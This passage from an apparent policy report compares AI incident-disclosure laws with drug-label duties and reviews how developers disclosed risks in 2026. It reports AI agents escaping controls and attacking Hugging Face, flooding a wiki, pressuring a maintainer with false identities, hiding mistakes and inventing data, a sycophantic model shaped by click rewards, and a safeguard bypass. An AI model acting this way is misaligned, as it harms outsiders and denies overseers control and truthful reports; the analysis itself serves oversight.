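Large developers also have to send the states summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Staff who find a dangerous ability this way might describe it in the next summary. Those summaries are confidential too, and they don't cover risks that arise only from customers' use. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, with a published summary, but the auditor will check compliance with the law's existing requirements, which don't include updating old reports.

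New York may be able to close part of this gap without a new law. The New York State Assembly bill, as introduced, lets the office that runs the program consider additional publication requirements, including requirements to publish information after a critical safety incident. The wording is broad enough that the office could also try to require updates about newly found risks, though a developer might challenge this in court.

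Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing frontier AI. It found only partial or vague alignment and described the law as a foundational but limited regime. It also questioned whether rules centered on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. That is a fair question about any transparency law, but SB 53 is weak even as a disclosure law if no one has to correct a published report that becomes badly wrong.

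### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice for these models gives more detailed instructions, and following it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the full code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025.

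Under the safety chapter, the first report is due within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate, but not to the public. The European categories are wider than the American ones in one important respect, because a single death can require a report even without loss of control or a larger catastrophe.

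The code also covers risks that have not yet caused an incident. Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's major risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. That could happen if users gain access to new tools, the model is used in new ways, or better tests show that the original assessment was wrong. The April discovery about biological weapons would be a clear example.

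If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating its report before releasing the changed version. Otherwise it has a "reasonable" time, with no fixed deadline. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules are much closer to the duty to maintain a drug label than anything in the state laws. However, the full report goes to the AI Office, and signatories have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A regulator may therefore learn of a new danger months before users do, or users may never hear about it.

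Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, so it would need to show that a company had broken the Act, even if the company had missed one of the code's deadlines.

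### Events that don't fit the definitions

Several events in 2026 show how little some of these definitions cover. In one, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI regarded this as misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in a way the company didn't intend. The Next Web points out that the incident fits neither the code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. It also seems to fall outside the state laws, since it isn't reported to have injured anyone, done enormous damage or involved deceiving OpenAI.

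A more serious case was the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. This looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code. Under SB 53, though, OpenAI would have to report the attack only if it had injured someone, caused harm on a catastrophic scale or involved the agents deceiving OpenAI. Getting past a technical barrier isn't necessarily deception. Even if the agents also hid their actions from OpenAI's monitors, the company would still have to decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

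The developer makes that decision first, and it is open to argument. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't check the state's files to see whether OpenAI filed one. The state can investigate for itself, and according to The Next Web, California's attorney general is reportedly looking into the attack.

In the cyber exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. The state laws cover deception "against the frontier developer," so lying to an outsider like the maintainer wouldn't count. But an ability to deceive strangers could be at least as dangerous to the public as an ability to deceive the company's own monitors.

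New York's original law might have covered more of these events. Its definition of a safety incident included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Another summary in the National Law Review lists critical failures of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model. The governor signed that version on December 19, 2025, and the narrower amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents got past OpenAI's controls, would likely have required a report under the original wording.

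There is still a reasonable case for the narrower definition. AI agents often do small things nobody asked for, such as deleting a file or opening an extra web page. If a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a day and do something unrequested in 1 of every 100,000, that is 100 events a day. The original law didn't require a report of every one, but staff would have had to decide within 72 hours which ones suggested a risk of critical harm. A cautious company might have reported hundreds of harmless events, and a state office with a small staff could have overlooked an important one.

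Uniform rules are also easier to follow. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. A company handling an emergency shouldn't have to spend its first day working out which of three definitions the incident meets. According to a California State Assembly analysis, incident reporting is meant to track "severe or high-risk events," and a small agency can do that better if it receives only a few reports.

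These arguments are a better case for keeping the urgent reporting rule narrow than for having no rule for anything else. The FDA gets urgent reports of serious, unexpected cases and periodic reports of most others. A state could likewise keep the 72-hour deadline for critical incidents and require a quarterly list of lesser ones. The arguments also don't justify leaving a transparency report uncorrected. Developers would rarely have to make major corrections and would publish them themselves, so the state would have little extra work.

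### Federal law and California's next proposals

In their September Reuters article, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to tell the public about dangerous behavior or alarming new abilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. A company that discovers such behavior during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it.

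The explainer says California's law requires companies to publish how they assess risks, but it leaves out the law's rules on incident reports. Those rules are a partial exception to the explainer's conclusion, because a developer may have to report that its model deceived it even if the deception has not yet harmed anyone. But the developer reports this to the state, so Merken and Scarcella's answer about disclosure to the public still holds.

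Some federal and state laws written for other problems can apply to AI developers. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that hides known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. An AI model's newly found ability to help design weapons would not in itself involve a data breach, and the rule for public companies would not apply to a privately held developer.

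A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behavior by their AI systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. This would cover some events that the state definitions miss. Another proposal in Congress would impose a duty of care, under which the Commerce Department could ask companies for evidence that they are taking precautions.

Even voluntary federal guidance can acquire legal force through the states. All three state laws let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. From that point, failing to meet the federal standard breaks state law. In Illinois, the federal document must also require comparable independent audits. Developers would still have to send New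 York copies of their incident reports at the same time as they send them to the federal authorities.

California may go further on its own. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations for AI safety legislation that it said were needed to close a gap in federal oversight. Varona (2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. That oversight could include a duty to correct old transparency reports, but developers would have no new obligations until lawmakers passed a bill.

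SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It doesn't require the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident."

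## How AI developers have disclosed risks they found late

US law rarely requires an AI developer to tell the public about a newly found risk, so companies mostly choose when to disclose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in one serious incident a day after working out what had happened. It acknowledged another only after outside researchers published the evidence.

| Case | Model in public use? | Began | Developer knew | Public told |
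|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | Yes | April 24, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | Within days, with a full account on May 2 |
| A way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Yes | After release on June 9, 2026 | By June 12, 2026 | June 12, with a full account on June 30 |
| Missing biology filters at Anthropic | Only contractors' access affected | May 2025 | Apparently by April 2026 | August 14, 2026 |
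| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki | Apparently in training or testing | May 24, 2026 | Probably by June 21, 2026 | September 4 by researchers, September 5 by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Mainly an internal model under test | July 11, 2026, with early signs in May | July 20, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |

### Five days of a faulty GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. Staff watched the early feedback and by Sunday, April 27, could see that the model was reinforcing people's anger and doubts and urging impulsive actions. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

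ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, criticized that post as "relatively thin." He much preferred the longer account of May 2, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

In its longer account, OpenAI gave a likely cause. During training, a model's answers are scored, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Suppose the main score gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the click score gives them 5 and 9. If only the main score counts, training favors the honest answer. If clicks make up 40 percent of the total, the honest answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favors flattery. OpenAI thought that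 several changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check, though it called this an early assessment.

OpenAI also revealed that, before the release, some of its expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the update scored well on the company's standard tests, the small group of users who tried it liked it, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call." A few testers' unease would be weak evidence for a public warning, but it was a good enough reason to spend a week checking.

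Afterward OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking one. It also admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to list known limitations when it announced future updates, including small ones. This would fill a gap, because OpenAI published system cards describing its safety testing only for big launches. The account doesn't mention any attempt to contact people who had acted on the faulty version's advice.

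### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defending software. Three days later it had to switch both off for everyone. The US government had applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

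Anthropic told the public about the order the day it arrived. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, gave a fuller explanation. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and issued the order. Anthropic's timeline doesn't include the date the company first heard of the technique, so it is unknown how long the company took to react.

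Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days.

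The comparison with other models comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to get Fable 5 back on sale. According to Anthropic, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, customers lost a useful product for almost three weeks over a minor finding. A government that hears of a bypass has few quick ways to judge how serious it is, and Anthropic noted that the industry had no agreed scale for rating severity.

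It has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on four points:

- how much the attacker gains compared with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack the bypass works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack;
- how easily other people could find the technique.

Anthropic says that in the most severe cases it will start deploying temporary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has also promised to notify the government quickly about significant bypasses. Neither promise includes a deadline for telling customers.

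### Anthropic corrects its February rating

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026. In the second, published on August 14, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low."

Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations." At the end of July, it had disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported a rating of "very low," but it chose the higher one because it had become less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor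 chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The report also disclosed a failure that had lasted eleven months. In May 2025 Anthropic started using filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so nobody reviewed the exchanges.

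To find out whether anyone had misused this access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and staff had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

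This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 searched, since staff had no reason to read a transcript it had missed. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk. It also wrote that, after finding the gap, it considered it more likely that similar undiscovered problems existed.

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, which did not cover the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low." Anyone who relied on the original rating waited about six months for the correction, including about four months after the filters were in place.

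In April 2026, an outside tip also led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to several models. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biology filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it but took about four months to describe it, also in the August report.

Developers still keep some information secret. Before publishing, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. Anthropic included the resulting review, which criticized the company for redacting an entire incident, described that incident as among the most informative about its models' behavior, and suggested publishing a less detailed version. Although a company's own model is hardly an independent auditor,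 Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair.

The two reports are also harder to compare because Anthropic changed one of its danger thresholds between them. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only that the models did not meet the threshold could miss that it had changed.

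### Two summer incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents first managed to write to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, on May 24, 2026. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents made most of their roughly 18,000 posts there over the next month, under more than 3,700 names. They appear to have been working on timed research tasks, like those a model does in training or testing, and they used the wiki to share answers. A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, but the agents posted new ones.

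On June 21, visitors using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began reading the site as a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. This timing, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), strongly suggests that someone at OpenAI had found the problem, although network addresses can't show who it was or whether managers knew.

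The public learned of the episode on September 4, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the posts they had recovered from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on September 5, 76 days after the visits from its network began. According to The Next Web, Reuters had reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing. Reuters relied partly on two anonymous sources, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their findings before publication.

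OpenAI handled the attack on Hugging Face differently. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, during tests of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on July 19 about suspicious activity in their own systems and connected it to the intrusion on July 20. By July 21, they had notified Hugging Face and the public. A full technical report followed on August 26.

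The difference came largely from how OpenAI classified the two events. It treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, for which it had an established response process. It treated the wiki posts as misalignment, which it regarded as a research subject to describe in system cards and similar publications. It had already described comparable behavior in its safety notes for GPT-5.6. A careful reader of those notes might have learned that such behavior was possible, but the wiki's moderator could not have used them to find out who was filling the site.

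Even the one-day figure for Hugging Face depends on when one starts counting. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the managers who handled it did not know how significant the message board was. They fixed the immediate faults, and the tests resumed. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It told no one outside the company until about eight weeks after the first sighting, and the attack happened in the sixth or seventh week.

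The main model in the attack was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards in its customers' versions. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make attacks on computer infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in such tests. Ordinary use was therefore probably much safer than the test, but customers had good reason to want that figure, which OpenAI could produce only after investigating.

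OpenAI has since required automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

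### Six days, twelve days or longer

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki posts on September 5, it promised to publish disclosure rules in the coming weeks. It announced them eleven days later, along with six incidents it had not previously disclosed. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a process in which any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. Safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

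| Track | When OpenAI promises a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed limit |

OpenAI may issue a first notice before it has finished investigating, and it can delay releasing details for legal or security reasons. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leaders. The company says it will favor disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident matters.

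The rules are voluntary, and the reviewers choose the track. Suppose an OpenAI employee had flagged the wiki posts on June 22, and the reviewers had decided that the posts needed only a minor investigation. If the count started that day, the public report would have been due by July 9, eight weeks before the company's actual statement. But the reviewers could easily have put the posts on the third track, which has no deadline, because it is generally for complex cases involving other organizations and the wiki belonged to someone else. The Hugging Face case would have gone on that track too, although OpenAI disclosed it faster than any of its new deadlines requires.

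If the six-day count begins only when reviewers choose a track, a case could wait for weeks before the count starts. To make the promise easy to check, a company could publish the dates when each incident happened, when an employee flagged it and when reviewers assigned the track.

The six incidents show how long such cases went undisclosed. In October and January, models uploaded data and an image from their tasks to public file-sharing sites without asking the user. The public learned of these uploads about eleven and eight months later. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another case, a model made up earnings figures it needed but couldn't find.

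Not every case shows how a product behaves, because some of this happened in training and an unreleased model related to OpenAI's Astra caused one of the other incidents. The case most relevant to customers is GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to invent data during training. Training may have removed it, or the released model may have kept some of it. Someone who used the model to compile figures in August would have checked its work more carefully after reading about this.

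Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. He attributed the incidents to inadequate security controls and to models that had improved faster than expected.

### What the companies' standing policies promise

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI 2026), four days after the first wiki post, to explain how it complies with California's law and the European code. In it, OpenAI says that staff will investigate possible incidents they learn of from monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and that it will inform the authorities of legally reportable incidents by the legal deadline. The policy sets no deadline for telling the public about incidents that no law covers, a gap that the September rules partly fill.

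The framework also accounts for abilities discovered late by treating a one-time test as showing only the minimum a model can do. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI follows the European code's rule on updating a model report when the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, such as after a serious incident.

OpenAI will skip the code's six-monthly update for one of its most capable models if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The second exception saves staff from updating a report shortly before a new one replaces it. But customers often keep using an older model after a new one is released, and the new model's report may not describe the older model's problems.

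Anthropic's Risk Reports are public and cover several models at once, but they are slow. The August report covered events up to July 15. If staff had discovered a problem on July 16, and the next report came six months after the last, the public would read about it in mid-February 2027, about seven months later. With a three-month interval, the wait would be about four months. Anthropic can announce urgent problems separately, as it did with the cyberattacks in July, so the periodic reports work best for faults that seem minor alone but change the overall estimate of risk.

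The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for volunteering alarming information but thought that a month between the report's cutoff and its publication was now "quite a while." He was also skeptical of Anthropic's claim that it would notice if its models behaved badly. In the tests that led to the July disclosure, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic found this only when it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI.

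Independent checks could help with that problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research group GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting. Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a report and approve the reviewers, according to the Anthropic policy log. The Trust did not request one for the August report.

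METR (2026), an outside group, had already reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. In May, it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published two reviews, one of the text it originally received and one that took the expected changes into account, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR thought of the text before Anthropic changed it.

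## Where the drug model fits AI and where it fails

Writers on AI policy have compared AI models to drugs for years, but mostly to argue about whether a regulator should approve models before release. They have paid much less attention to how warnings change after a drug goes on sale. Applying that part of the drug system to AI avoids several of the usual objections to approval but raises other problems.

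### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to the 2026 executive order

Andrew Tutt made an early version of the comparison in "An FDA for Algorithms." AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his view that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, and that the FDA's history of crises could help a new regulator avoid repeating them. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability.

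The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on interviews with 20 experts and used the FDA's review of high-risk medical software as its main example. It found that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, are at least as complex as such software and may pose equally severe risks. It recommended requiring approval before release. It also proposed an easy way for users to complain, reporting of incidents and near misses, and a duty to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful.

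The AI Now Institute thought the FDA's methods best fit specific applications, such as hospital tools, because a regulator can test whether a tool does its job safely. Nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. *Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless urged governments to consider approval rules for frontier models. *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) made the narrower proposal of drug-style labels for hospital AI.

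*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called for better monitoring of AI models in use and gave FAERS and MedWatch as examples of reporting systems. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) noted that such reports can also improve tests of later products. For example, after an FDA database showed that some medical devices failed more often for certain racial groups, new guidelines called for better representation of those groups in device trials.

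In May 2026, White House adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying an order that would require AI models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug," before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that followed in June made testing voluntary. Just Security described this as the end of the "FDA for AI" idea, but noted that the order also created a government benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities, which a mandatory system would need.

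Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, argued in *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary program was really compulsory licensing with requirements nobody knew. He cited the government's action against Fable 5 and its request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that officials could use such a system to punish companies they disliked.

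Several AI leaders want binding rules. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. His main example is the aviation regulator. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body that would receive models up to 30 days before release. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, prefers the drug comparison and thinks developers should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

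Critics of approval mostly object to its scope and delay. Ball argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of general-purpose AI are so varied that a single licensing body would struggle to cover them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that many models last only 10 to 15 months and that a late approval would keep useful tools from the public. Neither objection applies to a duty to correct a system card, which would not delay any release.

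However, the short life of AI models is a reason not to copy the FDA's timetable. A full dispute over a drug label takes about 115 days, which is between a quarter and two-fifths of a model's time on the market. A required study like the one on long-term opioid use, which took more than seven years to lead to a label change, would outlast several generations of models.

### No approved text, and no doctor to read it

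When the FDA orders a new warning, it changes a label it has already approved, and it can compare the new evidence with the company's data. No authority has approved an AI developer's system card, so an official who wanted to correct one would have no agreed version to start from.

A correction needs a published claim, evidence that the claim is wrong, and someone with a duty to change it. It doesn't strictly need a regulator. Even in the drug system, a company can use a CBE-0 supplement to add a new warning to the label before the FDA approves the wording.

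AI's lack of an approval step matters more for enforcement. The AI Now Institute attributes much of the FDA's power to its control over which drugs reach the market, and notes that this power weakens once a drug is on sale. A drug company still has a reason to cooperate then, because it will need the FDA's approval for its next product. An AI regulator without that kind of control would have to rely mainly on penalties, and the largest developers can treat an ordinary fine as a business expense.

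Outsiders would also find it harder to check a correction for an AI model than for a drug. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) contrasts AI companies' private testing with clinical trials, and reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. The contrast is slightly overstated, since drug companies also run most of their own trials, but they must follow FDA rules and give the agency the results.

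A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, but its developer can still say which tasks it has tested and what went wrong in each. The developer of Ghassemi's billing-code model, for example, could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions, and update the disclosure if a hospital later found the same bias for another condition. Ghassemi told MIT News that she expected disclosure requirements to change what developers do before release. A developer that must reveal that it trained a model only on conversations with men has a reason to collect conversations with other people.

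The lack of anyone in the doctor's role is a more serious weakness in the comparison. Doctors can refuse to prescribe a drug they distrust, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. The AI Now Institute calls this a second line of defense that AI mostly lacks. The person an AI system harms may also not be its user. If an employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, a revised system card will at best reach the employer, who may have little incentive to act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested creating an AI ombudsman to take complaints from affected people and giving those people legal remedies. A duty to warn would still help customers such as hospitals, which can employ someone to read the warnings.

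### Warnings that could help attackers

A warning that a drug may damage the liver is almost useless to criminals. But if a developer announces that a particular prompt makes its model write working malware, criminals can use that prompt. Even if the announcement leaves out the prompt, they may learn from it which model is worth trying.

Software companies already deal with this problem through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, giving the maker time to fix it before the details become public. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies this approach to flaws the company finds in other organizations' software. A security engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI reports it privately, with instructions for reproducing the flaw where possible. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maker's consent.

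The policy allows publication without consent if, for example:

- there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw;
- the software's maker can't be reached or doesn't respond;
- the maker is unlikely to fix the flaw, or has not tried hard enough;
- the law requires disclosure.

In the first of these cases, attackers already know about the flaw, so secrecy has largely stopped protecting anyone. In the next two, waiting is unlikely to produce a fix. But OpenAI doesn't commit to a strict publication timeline and reserves the right to depart from the policy. When the flaw is in someone else's software, OpenAI can at least press the maker to act. When a developer finds a flaw in its own model, it is both the finder and the maker, so there may be no outsider who knows to press for a fix.

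*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed extending the process beyond security holes to other faults in AI models. In 2025, more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies give outsiders permission to probe their models. According to MIT News, the group also asked for a standard report form, channels at large companies for receiving reports, and a way for developers to share information about flaws.

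At the time, people who found a flaw in an AI system usually emailed the developer and heard nothing more, or posted about it on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. Longpre pointed out that neither guarantees a fix. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, he calls the situation "a little bit of the Wild West."

The idea has since led to a working demonstration called FLARE-AI. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes it as a shared route for reporting flaws and incidents. It can send reports to VINCE, an established platform for software vulnerabilities. Specialists there review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security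 Gap Across AI Platforms*. When an outsider finds a flaw, this process could provide the outside pressure that is missing when only the developer knows about it.

Many AI risks don't need this secrecy. It depends on who could use the information:

| What someone finds after release | What a user could do with a notice | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous medical advice | Stop relying on it and recheck earlier advice | Very little |
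| An agent goes beyond its instructions | Limit its access and examine its past actions | Usually little |
| A prompt gets past the safeguards | Very little, unless the user runs a product built on the model | A method of attack, if the notice includes the prompt |
| The model can help make a biological weapon | Almost nothing | A reason to choose that model |

For the first two rows, the case for secrecy is weak, and the drug model of prompt public warning fits well. For the last two, a developer can still describe the type of risk, the affected versions and the status of the fix without explaining how to cause the harm. For example, in its June 30 account of the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic described what the technique had led the model to do and how often the new filter blocked it.

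Secrecy has limits, because people who find ways around safeguards often share them online. If a method is already circulating, a developer that says nothing may leave hospitals and businesses unaware of it without keeping it from attackers. The danger to the public is therefore a good reason to delay releasing technical details, but it does little to justify hiding the existence of a problem indefinitely.

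### Repairing a hosted model

In the same interview with MIT News, Ghassemi noted that hospitals have service contracts for their medical equipment, so if an MRI machine is miscalibrated, the manufacturer sends a technician to fix it. A hosted AI model is more like that machine than a pill. As the Ada Lovelace Institute observed, a company that provides a model through its own servers usually has enough control to reduce or correct a new risk.

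Drug safety advisories reduced use of the affected drugs by only about 6 percent on average, whereas a filter on a developer's servers can apply to every conversation as soon as it is turned on. A developer that can fix a dangerous fault today should do so before polishing a notice about it.

But repairing a model doesn't fix the output it has already produced. Suppose a coding model puts the same security hole in 1 of every 500 programs it writes, and customers use it to write a million programs before the developer notices. After the repair, new programs won't have the hole, but 2,000 faulty ones are still in use. Their owners won't know to look for it unless someone tells them.

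Fixing a model can also cause new problems. Fable 5's new filter refused harmless programming requests more often, so a customer whose software stopped working needed to know about the change. A hospital that has tested a model for a particular task may need to test it again, even after a beneficial update.

If a developer can't repair a model quickly, it can withdraw the model or take a milder step, such as disconnecting the model from the internet, blocking questions on one subject, or limiting a dangerous function to trusted customers. The legal duty that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed would allow these milder steps.

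The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 showed how quickly the government can act against a hosted model and how much damage a mistaken suspension could do. Ball's complaint about unknown requirements is therefore stronger against shutdown orders than against a duty to publish warnings. A mistaken warning can do lasting damage too, as varenicline's did, but customers can keep using the product while someone corrects the warning.

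### Open-weight models

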